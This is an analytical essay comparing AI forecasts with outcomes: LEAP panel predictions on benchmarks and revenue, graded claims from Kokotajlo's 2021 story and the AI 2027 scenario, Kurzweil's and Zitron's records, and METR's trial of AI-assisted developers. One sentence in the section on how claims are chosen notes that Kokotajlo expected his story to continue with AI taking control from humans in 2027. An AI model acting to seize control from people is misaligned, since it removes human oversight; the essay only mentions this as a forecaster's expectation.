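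In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, as METR measures it. The best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Within three weeks, the best figure had risen by 84% of the 1.9 hours that the median expert had expected over eight months.

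The superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group. The median superforecaster expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. The superforecasters had also changed their minds more about AI's importance. In 2025 and again in 2026, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where a technology such as credit cards scores 7 and electricity scores 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, closing about half of the gap between them in nine months. Readiness to revise should help with forecasting any subject, but the superforecasters also had more to revise because they started further from the truth about AI progress.

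AI specialists made the largest error, in a forecast about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, though formal validation could take several years. He adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

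### What the panel expected of AI's use

The panel's forecasts about use have held up better so far. The table sets some of them beside the capability forecasts.

| Measure | Type of question | Forecast | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Trend | 75% in 2030 (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hardest problems | Trend | 14% in 2026 (experts) | At least 33% by the end of 2025 |
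| Software task at 80% success | Trend | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 (experts) | 3.1 hours by early May |
| Share of US work hours assisted by AI | Deployment | 4% in 2025 (experts) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Deployment | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| GDP and employment | Deployment | No large effects yet (most forecasters) | No large effects |

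Every numerical forecast in the table was too low or looks likely to be, but by different amounts. The outcome for work hours was about 1.4 times the forecast, while the LiveCodeBench Pro score was already 2.4 times the forecast a year before the deadline.

The work-hours forecast is less impressive than it looks, because it covered a much shorter period. Members forecast the 2025 figure during 2025. They also started from an outdated value of 2% instead of about 4.1%, so their forecast of 4% implied that use would double. Doubling from 4.1% would have given 8.2%, well above the actual 5.7%. The panel therefore underestimated the level of use even though its forecast assumed too much growth.

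Measured from the corrected value, a forecast of no change would have missed by 1.6 percentage points, and the panel missed by 1.7. The corrected value is the midpoint of an estimated range from 1.6% to 6.6%, so the uncertainty in the starting value is larger than the change the panel had to forecast.

The answer will come from a later edition of the St. Louis Fed study or from "a similar study" that the institute's expert panel selects, according to the wording quoted in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction market based on the same question. Two such studies could easily count assistance differently, which leaves room for further surprises. The experts' later forecasts were 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030.

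The superforecasters missed more clearly on revenue, which had passed their end-of-2026 forecast by July. The two companies' most recent reported figures, from October, add up to about $131 billion, which is 46% above the forecast with two months of the year left. Todd's median for the leading companies was $225 billion. He thinks this may prove too high, though he expects the outcome to fall within his range.

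Forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. They deserve some credit, since prominent people in the industry had predicted upheaval. But anyone who assumed no change would also have been right, as they would have been about most technologies in most years. The result therefore gives little reason to trust the panel on when such effects will begin.

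Todd answered both kinds of question, and five of his forecasts can be checked at least provisionally. Results on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were above his ranges. His ranges for METR's task length, AI-assisted work and revenue seem likely to contain the outcomes. Both misses were on trend questions, but three of the five questions were about trends, so two random misses would both fall on trend questions 30% of the time.

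Todd gives two reasons why he expected too little progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misunderstood how benchmark scores rise. A rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the ratio of solved to unsolved problems. Someone who assumed the same progress would raise a score of 10% only to 12% would therefore forecast far too low. Todd thinks his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

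### What an accuracy report from LEAP could show

The institute does not seem to have published a full accuracy report for the panel. Todd's comparison is useful, but it covers only a handful of questions, which he chose for an essay arguing that people underestimated AI. Results across all the questions could be different, particularly for deployment questions, most of which are not yet due.

Some of those questions will resolve soon. In late 2025, members forecast that recent graduates and others with at most a year's experience would stay at about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies. They also forecast leading AI companies' value per employee at the end of 2026, giving a 25% chance that it would be $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more. Both outcomes depend on more than model quality, so these questions would contrast well with the benchmark questions.

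The Forecasting Research Institute has said it wants to find the members who were most accurate on questions like LiveCodeBench Pro and see what they believe about other topics. That would again compare accuracy with opinion. To find out whether members rank similarly on deployment questions, it would have to score the same people on both kinds of question once the deployment outcomes are known.

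LEAP may be just large enough to detect a relationship between the two skills. Suppose their true correlation is 0.8 and each member has answered ten resolved questions of each kind. If a single question has a reliability of 0.05, as in the earlier example, about 100 members would be enough. If the reliability is 0.02, as the geopolitical tournament implies, it would take about 420, slightly more than all the experts and superforecasters on the panel. Because all members face the same outcomes, a single surprise such as the jump in mathematics could still determine much of their ranking.

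Some answers will need special care because they forecast the panel's own later opinions. One question asked members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. In comments on *Introducing LEAP*, readers objected that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, and the institute revised its account. The forecast share can differ greatly from the probability. If everyone were certain that 23% of members would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, but the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero. The panel's question about human-level AI also depends on members' opinions, specifically whether more than half agree that such AI exists.

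### How one superforecaster worked on two questions

Dan Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute how he made his forecasts for driverless taxis and the Millennium Prize Problems. He began both by reading the question almost as a lawyer would, then relied on very different evidence for each.

For driverless taxis, he checked what counted as a ride-hailing trip and whether the engineering body that defines levels of automation might change its definitions before 2030. He noticed that the starting figure of 0.27% included only Waymo, and that Tesla, Uber and Lyft might not publish comparable data, which would make the final share harder to calculate. He read about Waymo's history and looked at how other technologies had spread, usually slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off. He judged that driverless taxis were near the start of the fast part. Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs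 analysis suggested that trips were doubling each year, and he made that his central forecast.

Finally, he imagined that his forecast was wrong and asked why. Regulators might be unusually lenient, and Elon Musk might turn a large number of existing Teslas into driverless taxis at once. An accident might also set off a backlash. With annual doubling, even one year without growth halves the result, so his forecast of 17.3% for 2030 would fall to a little under 9%.

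The mathematics question had no such series. One prize problem has been solved since the prizes were announced in 2000, but many of the problems are much older, and Mayland estimated that on average they had been open for around a century. He said he did not know whether scores on mathematical benchmarks were a useful guide. The largest influence on his forecast was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland gave a 40% chance by 2030, about twice the panel's median for either group.

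Hassabis's timing seems to have been close, although it was OpenAI that announced the Navier–Stokes solution. Mayland gave weight to an executive's optimism about what AI would be able to do, but discounted other people's optimism about how soon driverless cars would spread. Todd's comparison supports the first judgement, since company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about capabilities. The second has yet to be tested because the taxi forecast is for 2027.

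The score still depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait, under which a solution from September 2026 cannot count by the end of 2027. Mayland had given a solution by then a 2% chance because of this rule, and he will probably receive a Brier score of 0.0004. Todd calls his own 7% for December 2027 "woefully off", but if that was his answer to LEAP's question, it should score 0.005, which is excellent. Brier scores would then rate both men as accurate, although Todd says he completely failed to foresee the development.

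### Whether trends are the easy part

The experts and superforecasters in the XPT and LEAP had most trouble with capabilities, which would surprise many people who follow AI. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that politics, the economy and culture are much harder to predict than capabilities. Some people, Nardo writes, earned their reputations by predicting capabilities. They took steady lines on logarithmic graphs seriously even when the implications sounded like science fiction, but Nardo thinks the methods that worked for capabilities often fail in those other areas.

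Part of the answer is that Nardo is describing forecasters who extended the trend, while most members of the two panels, and to some extent Todd, expected it to slow down. A well-informed person who doubts that a trend can last may find it very hard to forecast, even if it is easy for someone willing to extend it. This explanation fits the results of AI Digest's 2025 respondents, who were unusually bullish, came close on several benchmarks and underestimated revenue.

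Forecast errors also tend to be larger for quantities that can change quickly. A benchmark score can go from near zero to near its maximum within two years, while the share of work hours that involve AI changes more slowly because it depends on the routines of millions of people. A forecaster with no insight into either will usually be further off on the benchmark. Measuring how much of the actual change forecasters anticipated helps account for this difference. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the median expert expected a rise of about 7 percentage points from a starting score of 6.7%, but the score had already risen by 26 points, so the expert anticipated 28% of the change. On work hours, the panel expected a rise of 2 points from the value it was shown, and the actual rise from that value was 3.7 points, so the panel anticipated 54% of the change. With the corrected starting value, the panel anticipated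 none of the change, so the apparent advantage on deployment questions is due to an error in the survey.

The deployment questions in the table are also the easier kind, because they concern totals over whole industries or countries, in which many separate surprises cancel out. Nardo is thinking of political and cultural events, where one decision can change the outcome. LEAP's results so far are consistent with the claim that a named product or law is harder to forecast than a benchmark, but they contradict the assumption that specialists and proven generalists can be relied on to forecast benchmarks.

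If a panel is wrong about capabilities but roughly right about use, either capabilities have little short-run effect on use or two errors have partly cancelled. For example, a panel could get the work-hours figure right by expecting both slower progress and faster adoption than occurred. The growth rate implied by the 4% forecast suggests that something like this happened. If so, learning the true benchmark scores in advance might have made the forecast worse, unless members also learned that adoption would be slower than they thought.

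### An earlier review of forecasters and experts

Before either project had results, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb, looked for studies that compared the two groups on any subject and found surprisingly few. In several, the experts had aims other than accuracy, or there were too few experts to produce a good average. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were ahead by about 3%.

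The reviewers were 99% confident that good forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. The XPT later supported the first claim but cast doubt on the second, because its individual participants, including the superforecasters, failed to beat two very simple rules. Good forecasters may still beat simple models in geopolitics, where there is often no trend to extend.

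They also suggested, with only 40% confidence, that expertise might matter more in technical fields such as machine learning, because predicting how models will improve requires understanding how they work. They proposed recruiting machine-learning researchers who enjoy forecasting and keeping those with good records. The XPT's benchmark results give some support to this view, since the experts assigned higher probabilities to what actually happened. But the 2054 estimate for solving a major mathematical problem came from published AI researchers, and in 2026 LEAP's superforecasters expected faster progress on software tasks than its experts did. Technical knowledge does not seem to be enough without practice in forecasting.

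The review's most disputed point concerned the popular claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts had access to classified information. The claim comes from a 2013–2014 comparison of the tournament team that produced the superforecasters with an internal prediction market for analysts. The reviewers argued that the team owed part of its lead to a better way of combining forecasts, which gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. When the team's forecasters used a prediction market, as the analysts did, the two groups did about equally well.

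Critics replied that the comparison was not about superforecasters. Tim Oliver, commenting on the review, pointed out that the team's combined forecast drew on thousands of ordinary participants and only a few dozen superforecasters. The reviewers checked this with Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the team, and corrected their text. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment also objected that most of the studies in the review did not include superforecasters, and said that combining superforecasters with experts gives the best results.

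Two of the company's executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, accept that no direct comparison of superforecasters and analysts exists, but they cite two results as the closest available evidence. The team's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market over 139 questions, and a year later a prediction market made up only of superforecasters did about as well as that method. Because the results come from different years and sets of questions, the inference holds only if the method was equally strong in both. The company also sells superforecasters' services, which is a reason to read its account carefully, even though the executives acknowledge the lack of a direct comparison.

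Another commenter questioned whether the analysts were experts on what they were forecasting. The analysts could choose their own questions, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have forecast the price of the rouble for fun. LEAP's median expert forecast on driverless taxis has the same problem, because the experts may not specialize in driverless taxis. The commenter thought forecasting platforms were most useful for identifying real experts, since a record of accurate forecasts is better evidence of expertise than a doctorate. For AI deployments, that would mean scoring specialists' forecasts about products and laws instead of inferring their skill from their forecasts about benchmarks.

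## Published scenarios and personal records, graded claim by claim

Some forecasters publish scenarios of the coming years, with dozens of claims about training runs, products and politics. Such a scenario can show how well the same person forecasts different subjects. Nardo uses two of them, both led by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, to argue that people with strong records on AI capabilities have weaker records on politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture. Nardo thinks these subjects will increasingly decide what happens with AI. For example, job losses may cause a populist backlash, or tension over Taiwan may interrupt the supply of chips, and nobody can forecast either by extending a trend line.

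This argument is about how accurate forecasters are as a group, not how individuals rank. People who forecast politics less accurately than AI capabilities may still forecast politics better than almost everyone else.

### A scenario from 2021

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each year through 2026 as if the earlier years had happened as he described. He expected events to diverge quickly from the story, and he challenged anyone who later held this against him to produce a scenario they had written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. The challenge was reasonable, because his accuracy can't be compared with other forecasters' without such scenarios.

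Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. A reader had already graded the story's claims about 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). The verdicts below are based mainly on these two reviews. Claims are classified by the definitions of trend and deployment questions, not by Nardo's categories.

| Year | Claim | Type | Outcome |
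|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn text predictors into chatbots | Trend | Right |
| 2024 | Models write notes to themselves as they work | Trend | Right |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Trend | Close |
| 2024 | Nobody trains a substantially bigger model | Trend | Disputed |
| 2025 | Developers gain more from running models longer than from enlarging them | Trend | Right |
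| 2025 | AI matches experts at the board game Diplomacy | Trend | Wrong date (2022) |
| 2023 | Revenue repays training costs within about a year | Deployment | Right |
| 2023 | Driverless cars and drone delivery remain distant | Deployment | Right at the time |
| 2024 | Growth in chatbot users slows and the hype fades | Deployment | Wrong |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Deployment | Wrong |
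| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips with export controls | Deployment | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| 2024 | AI propaganda surges | Deployment | Mostly wrong |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work | Deployment | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Deployment | Right, but too low |
| 2026 | AI has not sped up world economic growth | Deployment | Right so far |
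| 2026 | Chatbots play video games with their users as friends | Deployment | Wrong |
| 2026 | The internet splits into ideological territories | Deployment | Wrong |
| 2026 | Chatbots discuss their feelings, and companies shape the answers | Deployment | Partly right |

Kokotajlo was right or close on four of the six trend claims (67%). He was right on five of the twelve deployment claims (42%), leaving out the two that were only partly right or badly timed. The difference supports Nardo only weakly, because changing one verdict among the trend claims would move the 67% figure by 17 percentage points.

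The gap in accuracy between technical and other claims also depends on how the claims are categorized. Nardo lists Kokotajlo's successes as "mostly technical" and includes the revenue forecast, the arrival of AI assistants and the chatbots that discuss their feelings. But revenue depends on customers, and companies decide what their chatbots may say. If these three claims count as technical, Kokotajlo was right on six of nine technical claims and three of nine others, and the gap grows from 25 to 33 percentage points. Nardo's lists also leave out some successes that were not technical, such as the forecast about economic growth.

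A different division of the deployment claims better separates those Kokotajlo got right from the rest. He was right on five of the six claims about how widely people would use AI or how much it would affect the economy, but not fully right on any of the five about what particular companies, governments or political groups would do. This is expected in theory, since totals are easier to forecast than one actor's choice. But such patterns are easy to find after seeing the results, so this one needs testing on other scenarios.

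Kokotajlo rejects the common view that people who expect fast AI progress overestimate how quickly the economy will adopt it. He told Collier that he had, if anything, slightly underestimated adoption, since he forecast hundreds of millions of chatbot users and now counts billions. Collier replied that building physical things is different, and Kokotajlo accepts that he was too optimistic about chip factories. According to *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, seven opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

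Kokotajlo's largest political error also came from extending a trend. In 2021, he thought many technology companies were using their moderation rules to favour the left. He assumed they would soon do this with AI, and that conservatives would respond by building their own internet, including email and payment systems. Instead, a few executives were able to reverse the trend. The companies became more neutral or changed sides, and Elon Musk bought Twitter.

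Kokotajlo understood the technology behind video-game companions, but his prediction about them failed for a commercial reason. He reasoned that developers already knew how to train AI to play games, so they would add games to chatbots. He had not considered how expensive it is for a model to process a game's images in real time, or how little extra revenue the feature would bring. He said he should have done more "napkin math about the business side".

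The verdict on propaganda is less certain than it looks in the table. Kokotajlo thinks he was probably wrong, but he also thinks it possible that the effect was as large as he predicted and nobody has noticed. People who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results, but benchmark scores are public. A grader can therefore be more confident about most trend claims than about a claim like this one.

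The reader's evaluation gives a count for each year:

| Year | Fully right | Ambiguous or partly right | Fully wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% to 50% and then 44%. After skimming the list, the evaluator had the impression that technical claims were more accurate than claims about society. However, most of the claims about propaganda and censorship were for 2024, the most distant of the three years. Kokotajlo may have done worse on them because of their subject, or because he was looking further ahead.

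### A scenario from 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. The team held about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. The scenario includes many figures that anyone could check later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they added a note raising the estimate to about 75%. Their fuller regrading, in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), gives 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they include and how they combine them.

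The method of averaging made a difference from the start. Seven of the 15 graded figures were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gave a pace of 75%, and the median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category first, which gave 58 to 66%, because they considered computing power less informative than direct measures of capability. They had chosen the less flattering method, but a reader who knows only the headline figure cannot tell how much of it comes from trends and how much from deployments. The main results can be separated:

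| Claim | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Trend | 74.5% |
| Growth in the length of coding task AI can do | Trend | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Growth in computing power | Trend | Mostly on pace; the largest training run may be behind |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of rivals | Trend | 0 to 2 months |
| Chinese models about 6 months behind | Trend | About 4 months on one index |
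| OpenAI's annualised revenue of $18 billion in 2025 | Deployment | About $20 billion |
| Company valuations of $500 billion by June 2025 | Deployment | OpenAI reached this by October |
| Personal-assistant agents struggle to win wide use | Deployment | Right |
| Coding agents begin to transform the profession | Deployment | Mostly right |
| AI becomes much more prominent among the public | Deployment | No change in the chosen survey |
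| China starts to centralise its AI labs in mid-2026 | Deployment | No sign of it |

The task-length result has two values because the team had published a graph with an error. Progress was on pace with a typical run of their model but well behind the published curve. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.5 points, while the team had expected 13.

These results do not show a simple advantage for trend questions. The revenue forecast was closer than the SWE-bench forecast, and the description of how people would use agents was good. Coding agents became more like employees, although Lifland and Kokotajlo saw little sign of people directing them through workplace chat programs, which the scenario had also predicted.

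The scenario's revenue forecast has already proved too low. It had the leading company earning at an annualised rate of $55 billion by the end of 2026. (The $35 billion in its chart is the total for the year.) OpenAI's rate had passed $40 billion by late August, triple its level a year earlier, as You and Bye report. Anthropic's rate was about $81 billion in October, 47% above the forecast. The team therefore underestimated revenue, as AI Digest's respondents did. Its error for 2025 was much smaller than theirs, but it had several months' more information.

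The forecast about China supports Nardo's argument better. In the scenario, the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and orders companies to share what they learn. Almost half of the country's AI computing power goes to a group led by one company, and over 80% of new chips go to a site beside a nuclear power station. Nardo points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. The team concedes in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* that it would probably have heard if the government had united them. The same part of the scenario was more accurate about China's technical position than about its government's response. The team still considers the scenario's figure of 12% for China's share of the world's AI computing power reasonable, and the scenario's estimate of the technical gap was also close.

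The team says its largest error was on public attention. The survey it had chosen showed no rise in AI's prominence over the year, but the team suspects the survey was a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent to its members. The error may still have been smaller than other people's, as Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, another team member, had beaten most of AI Digest's respondents on public concern.

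Both scenarios therefore support Nardo on politics and, to a lesser extent, on public opinion, but not on the economy as a whole. The early revenue forecasts did well, and the later ones were too low. The scenario's claims about late 2026 will add to the evidence once the year is over. They include turmoil in the job market for junior programmers, a 10,000-person protest in Washington and a 30% rise in the stock market.

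### Whether capability forecasts help with revenue

The AI Futures Project has also proposed a direct link between capability and revenue. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If that relationship held, a forecaster who was wrong by five points on the index would be wrong by a factor of about 2.2 (10^(5/15)) on revenue. Forecasting the index correctly would then greatly improve the revenue forecast.

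This relationship may not hold. Both quantities have risen steadily for years, and any two series that do so will appear closely related. The team notes that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power companies devote to customers. It expects growth to slow, and assumes a rate of five to seven times a year, although Anthropic has grown tenfold a year for several years. The relationship also concerns the leading company's total revenue, so it helps little in forecasting any one product.

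The team no longer tries to forecast political obstacles to AI in its main timeline. Its dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, without government action to slow it. Nardo sees this as part of a wider loss of precision, from the single future described in the 2021 story to the broad ranges the team now gives, and blames the growing importance of politics. But the technical questions have also become harder. The 2021 story covered the steps from text predictors to agents, whereas the 2025 scenario goes on to AI that automates its own development, and the team warns that its straight-line methods become much less reliable after 2026.

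### Kurzweil's curves

Futurists were extrapolating trends in computing long before the AI Futures Project. The best known is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose supporters credit him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu graded the online list that claim relied on and put its accuracy at 7%.

Kurzweil misjudged many technology trends as well as their effects. He believed that progress in most technologies was faster than exponential because each advance speeds up the next. To show this for computers, he fitted a curve to data for silicon chips and one much older point from before silicon, which bent the curve upwards. Luu recalls that chip engineers already expected the usual speed gains from smaller transistors to end soon, and that undergraduate courses taught this.

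Kurzweil made a similar error with life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that it was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. People would then gain remaining years faster than they used them up. Life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up.

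Comparing this with Kokotajlo's record shows that forecasters need to know what produces a curve and what might stop it, not just be willing to extend it. That knowledge is specific to a subject, so someone who has it for AI training may not have it for medicine or retail.

Luu also graded ten other futurists and commentators, or groups of them. Those who applied a few big ideas to every subject did poorly "whether or not their favored big ideas were correct". A person could be right that computing power would keep growing and still be wrong about what people would do with it. Steve Yegge, a programmer who wrote about the software industry, did much better, at 50%. Luu attributes this to Yegge's deep knowledge of the field and what he learned working at Amazon and Google. But Luu chose the more successful forecasters from memory, so they are not a fair sample of people with deep knowledge.

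### A sceptic's record

In 2026, Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, graded a writer who expects AI to fail both technically and commercially. Several of Zitron's claims were about named companies and products:

- In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026.
- Zitron said that Google no longer knew how to grow. Revenue growth at its parent company, Alphabet, rose from 14% in 2024 to 23% in the first half of 2026.
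- Google had forecast 500 million users for its Gemini app by the end of 2025. Zitron thought the figure so unrealistic that the chief executive should lose his job over it. Gemini reached 750 million.
- Zitron argued that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no realistic buyer. It sold for $60 billion.

Zitron had also said repeatedly in 2024 and 2025 that language models could not improve much further, but they did. His records on trends and deployments are therefore both poor, as one would expect if accuracy on the two went together. Still, a single belief, that AI is mostly hype, could have produced all these errors, just as general optimism can make a survey respondent look skilled on several questions at once.

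Luu thinks Zitron's reasoning was worse than his forecasting record. On Meta, Zitron relied on an outside company's estimate that Facebook was losing users, while Meta's own figures showed no lasting fall in users and its profits were growing. Someone who had read Meta's financial reports could have avoided this error without knowing anything about AI.

### Who chooses the claims

People who choose which forecasts to publish can make their records look better by choosing easy ones, or worse by choosing bold ones. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, mostly because Caplan bet against other people's rash predictions. In contrast, most of the 2025 predictions in the yearly collection of AI forecasts by the LessWrong writer jessicata were too optimistic. One person forecast a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test on which the best score was 37.2%. Another said that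 an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months. As jessicata notes, people who expect striking progress are more likely to make striking short-term forecasts. This explains how the collection can be too optimistic even though the panels of experts and superforecasters, who all had to answer the same questions, were too cautious.

An author can also end a scenario before the hardest part. Kokotajlo ended his 2021 story in 2026 because he found the next year too difficult and confusing to write about, so the evaluations cover only the years he felt able to describe. He later explained that he had expected the story to continue with AI taking control from humans in 2027.

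Graders choose which claims to count. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, read the posts behind them, and removed any that were untestable or almost certain to come true, such as the prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. Removing near-certain claims is sensible because they can hide failures on the others. Suppose someone makes 1,000 forecasts at 99% confidence, and the 990 trivial ones come true but the ten interesting ones do not. The forecaster is still perfectly calibrated and has an excellent average Brier score of 0.0099. But removing claims also gives the grader a lot of influence over the result, and Luu expects the grading post to contain several errors.

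### Who sets the standard

Graders often disagree about the same claim. Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* lists this among his most impressive forecasts, but Collier told him that companies had trained some bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed. Its evaluator spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. A language model without web access also graded the claims about 2022 and 2023, and its correctness scores differed from the evaluator's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2.

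Forecasts about how AI will be used can be especially hard to grade because they are often vague about what to count. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata marked this as false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is a poor measure. A commenter replied that counting lines was the natural reading of the forecast. Benchmark forecasts leave less room for such disputes, so strict grading of vague claims will tend to make deployment forecasts look worse.

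A claim's grade can also depend on when it is graded. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* sketched AI revenue reaching a rate of about $100 billion a year. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) judged actual revenue to be well behind, at $60 billion by the most generous estimate. By late August, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $105 billion. Whether the sketch now counts as correct depends on its deadline and on whether a grader may add companies' revenues together.

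A scenario's score can change depending on which claims are counted. *AI 2027 tracker* follows 53 claims from the 2025 scenario and rates 27 of them as confirmed, ahead or on track, which it reports as 51%. It rates four as behind and the other 22 as still emerging or not yet testable. Without those 22, the share would be 87%.

### Claims that depend on one another

Each year in a scenario builds on the one before, so its claims are not separate tests. If every step in a ten-step story has a 90% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about a 35% chance of coming true. Kokotajlo makes the same point about his own work but still thinks scenarios are valuable, because writing one reveals gaps that a list of probabilities would not.

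One wrong assumption can also produce several wrong claims. Kokotajlo's forecasts of AI propaganda, of chatbots that nudge their users' opinions and of a divided internet all rested on the assumption that powerful groups would quickly use AI to control what people believe. Counting them as three political failures exaggerates the evidence against him. His correct forecasts about chatbots, notes to self and agents likewise all followed from one good idea about what developers would do with text predictors.

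A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If n claims have an average correlation of r, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent claims. With an illustrative correlation of 0.3, the twelve deployment claims from 2021 are worth about 2.8 independent ones. The standard error of Kokotajlo's 42% success rate then rises from 14 to about 30 percentage points, which is more than the whole gap between his deployment claims and his trend claims.

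## Forecasts of what controlled trials of AI tools would find

Controlled trials of AI tools offer deployment questions that avoid many of the problems with grading scenarios. Forecasters write down a number before anyone knows the result, and the researchers have already decided what to measure. A control group shows what would have happened without the AI tool. If a hospital gives all its doctors an AI note-taker and they spend 10% less time on notes the next year, the drop might be due to a shorter form introduced at the same time. If the hospital instead picks half the doctors at random to get the tool, the shorter form affects both halves equally, and any difference between them is due to the tool or to chance. Forecasters are then predicting the tool's effect rather than just what tends to happen where people use it, a distinction that also matters for forecasts about laws.

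### Experienced programmers in early 2025

The best-known example is a trial by METR, which also produces the estimates of how long a task AI can complete. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random which tasks the developer could use AI for.

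The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without it. They mostly used the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Partway through the trial, METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. It described the design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and paid more for closer forecasts.

| Forecast | Change in time per task with AI | Distance from the result |
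|---|---|---|
| Economists | −39% | 58 points |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 57 points |
| Developers | −24% | 43 points |
| No effect | 0% | 19 points |
| Result | +19% | – |

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The 95% confidence interval was 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but all three average forecasts were far outside this range. None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown, although at least one economist did.

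The experts may have relied on earlier trials. Two of these found that AI cut the time for coding tasks by 56% and 21%. The average, 38.5%, is almost exactly what both groups of experts forecast. But those trials used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server. METR's developers were working on projects they already knew well, which averaged over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the projects' size and the developers' familiarity with them contributed to the slowdown, along with the AI's unreliability and its lack of information about each project's unwritten conventions. The experts had been told about the projects but seem to have given this information too little weight.

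The developers knew the projects best and made the closest forecast, but they still expected AI to save time when it actually slowed them down. Even after doing the work, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. One possible reason is that nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so a developer never sees how long it would have taken without it.

The developers overestimated how much AI would help overall, but their forecasts were more useful for identifying which tasks it would help more. Predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.64 for tasks done with AI and 0.59 for tasks done without it. On the tasks where developers expected AI to save the most time, it did not slow them down.

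### METR's later results

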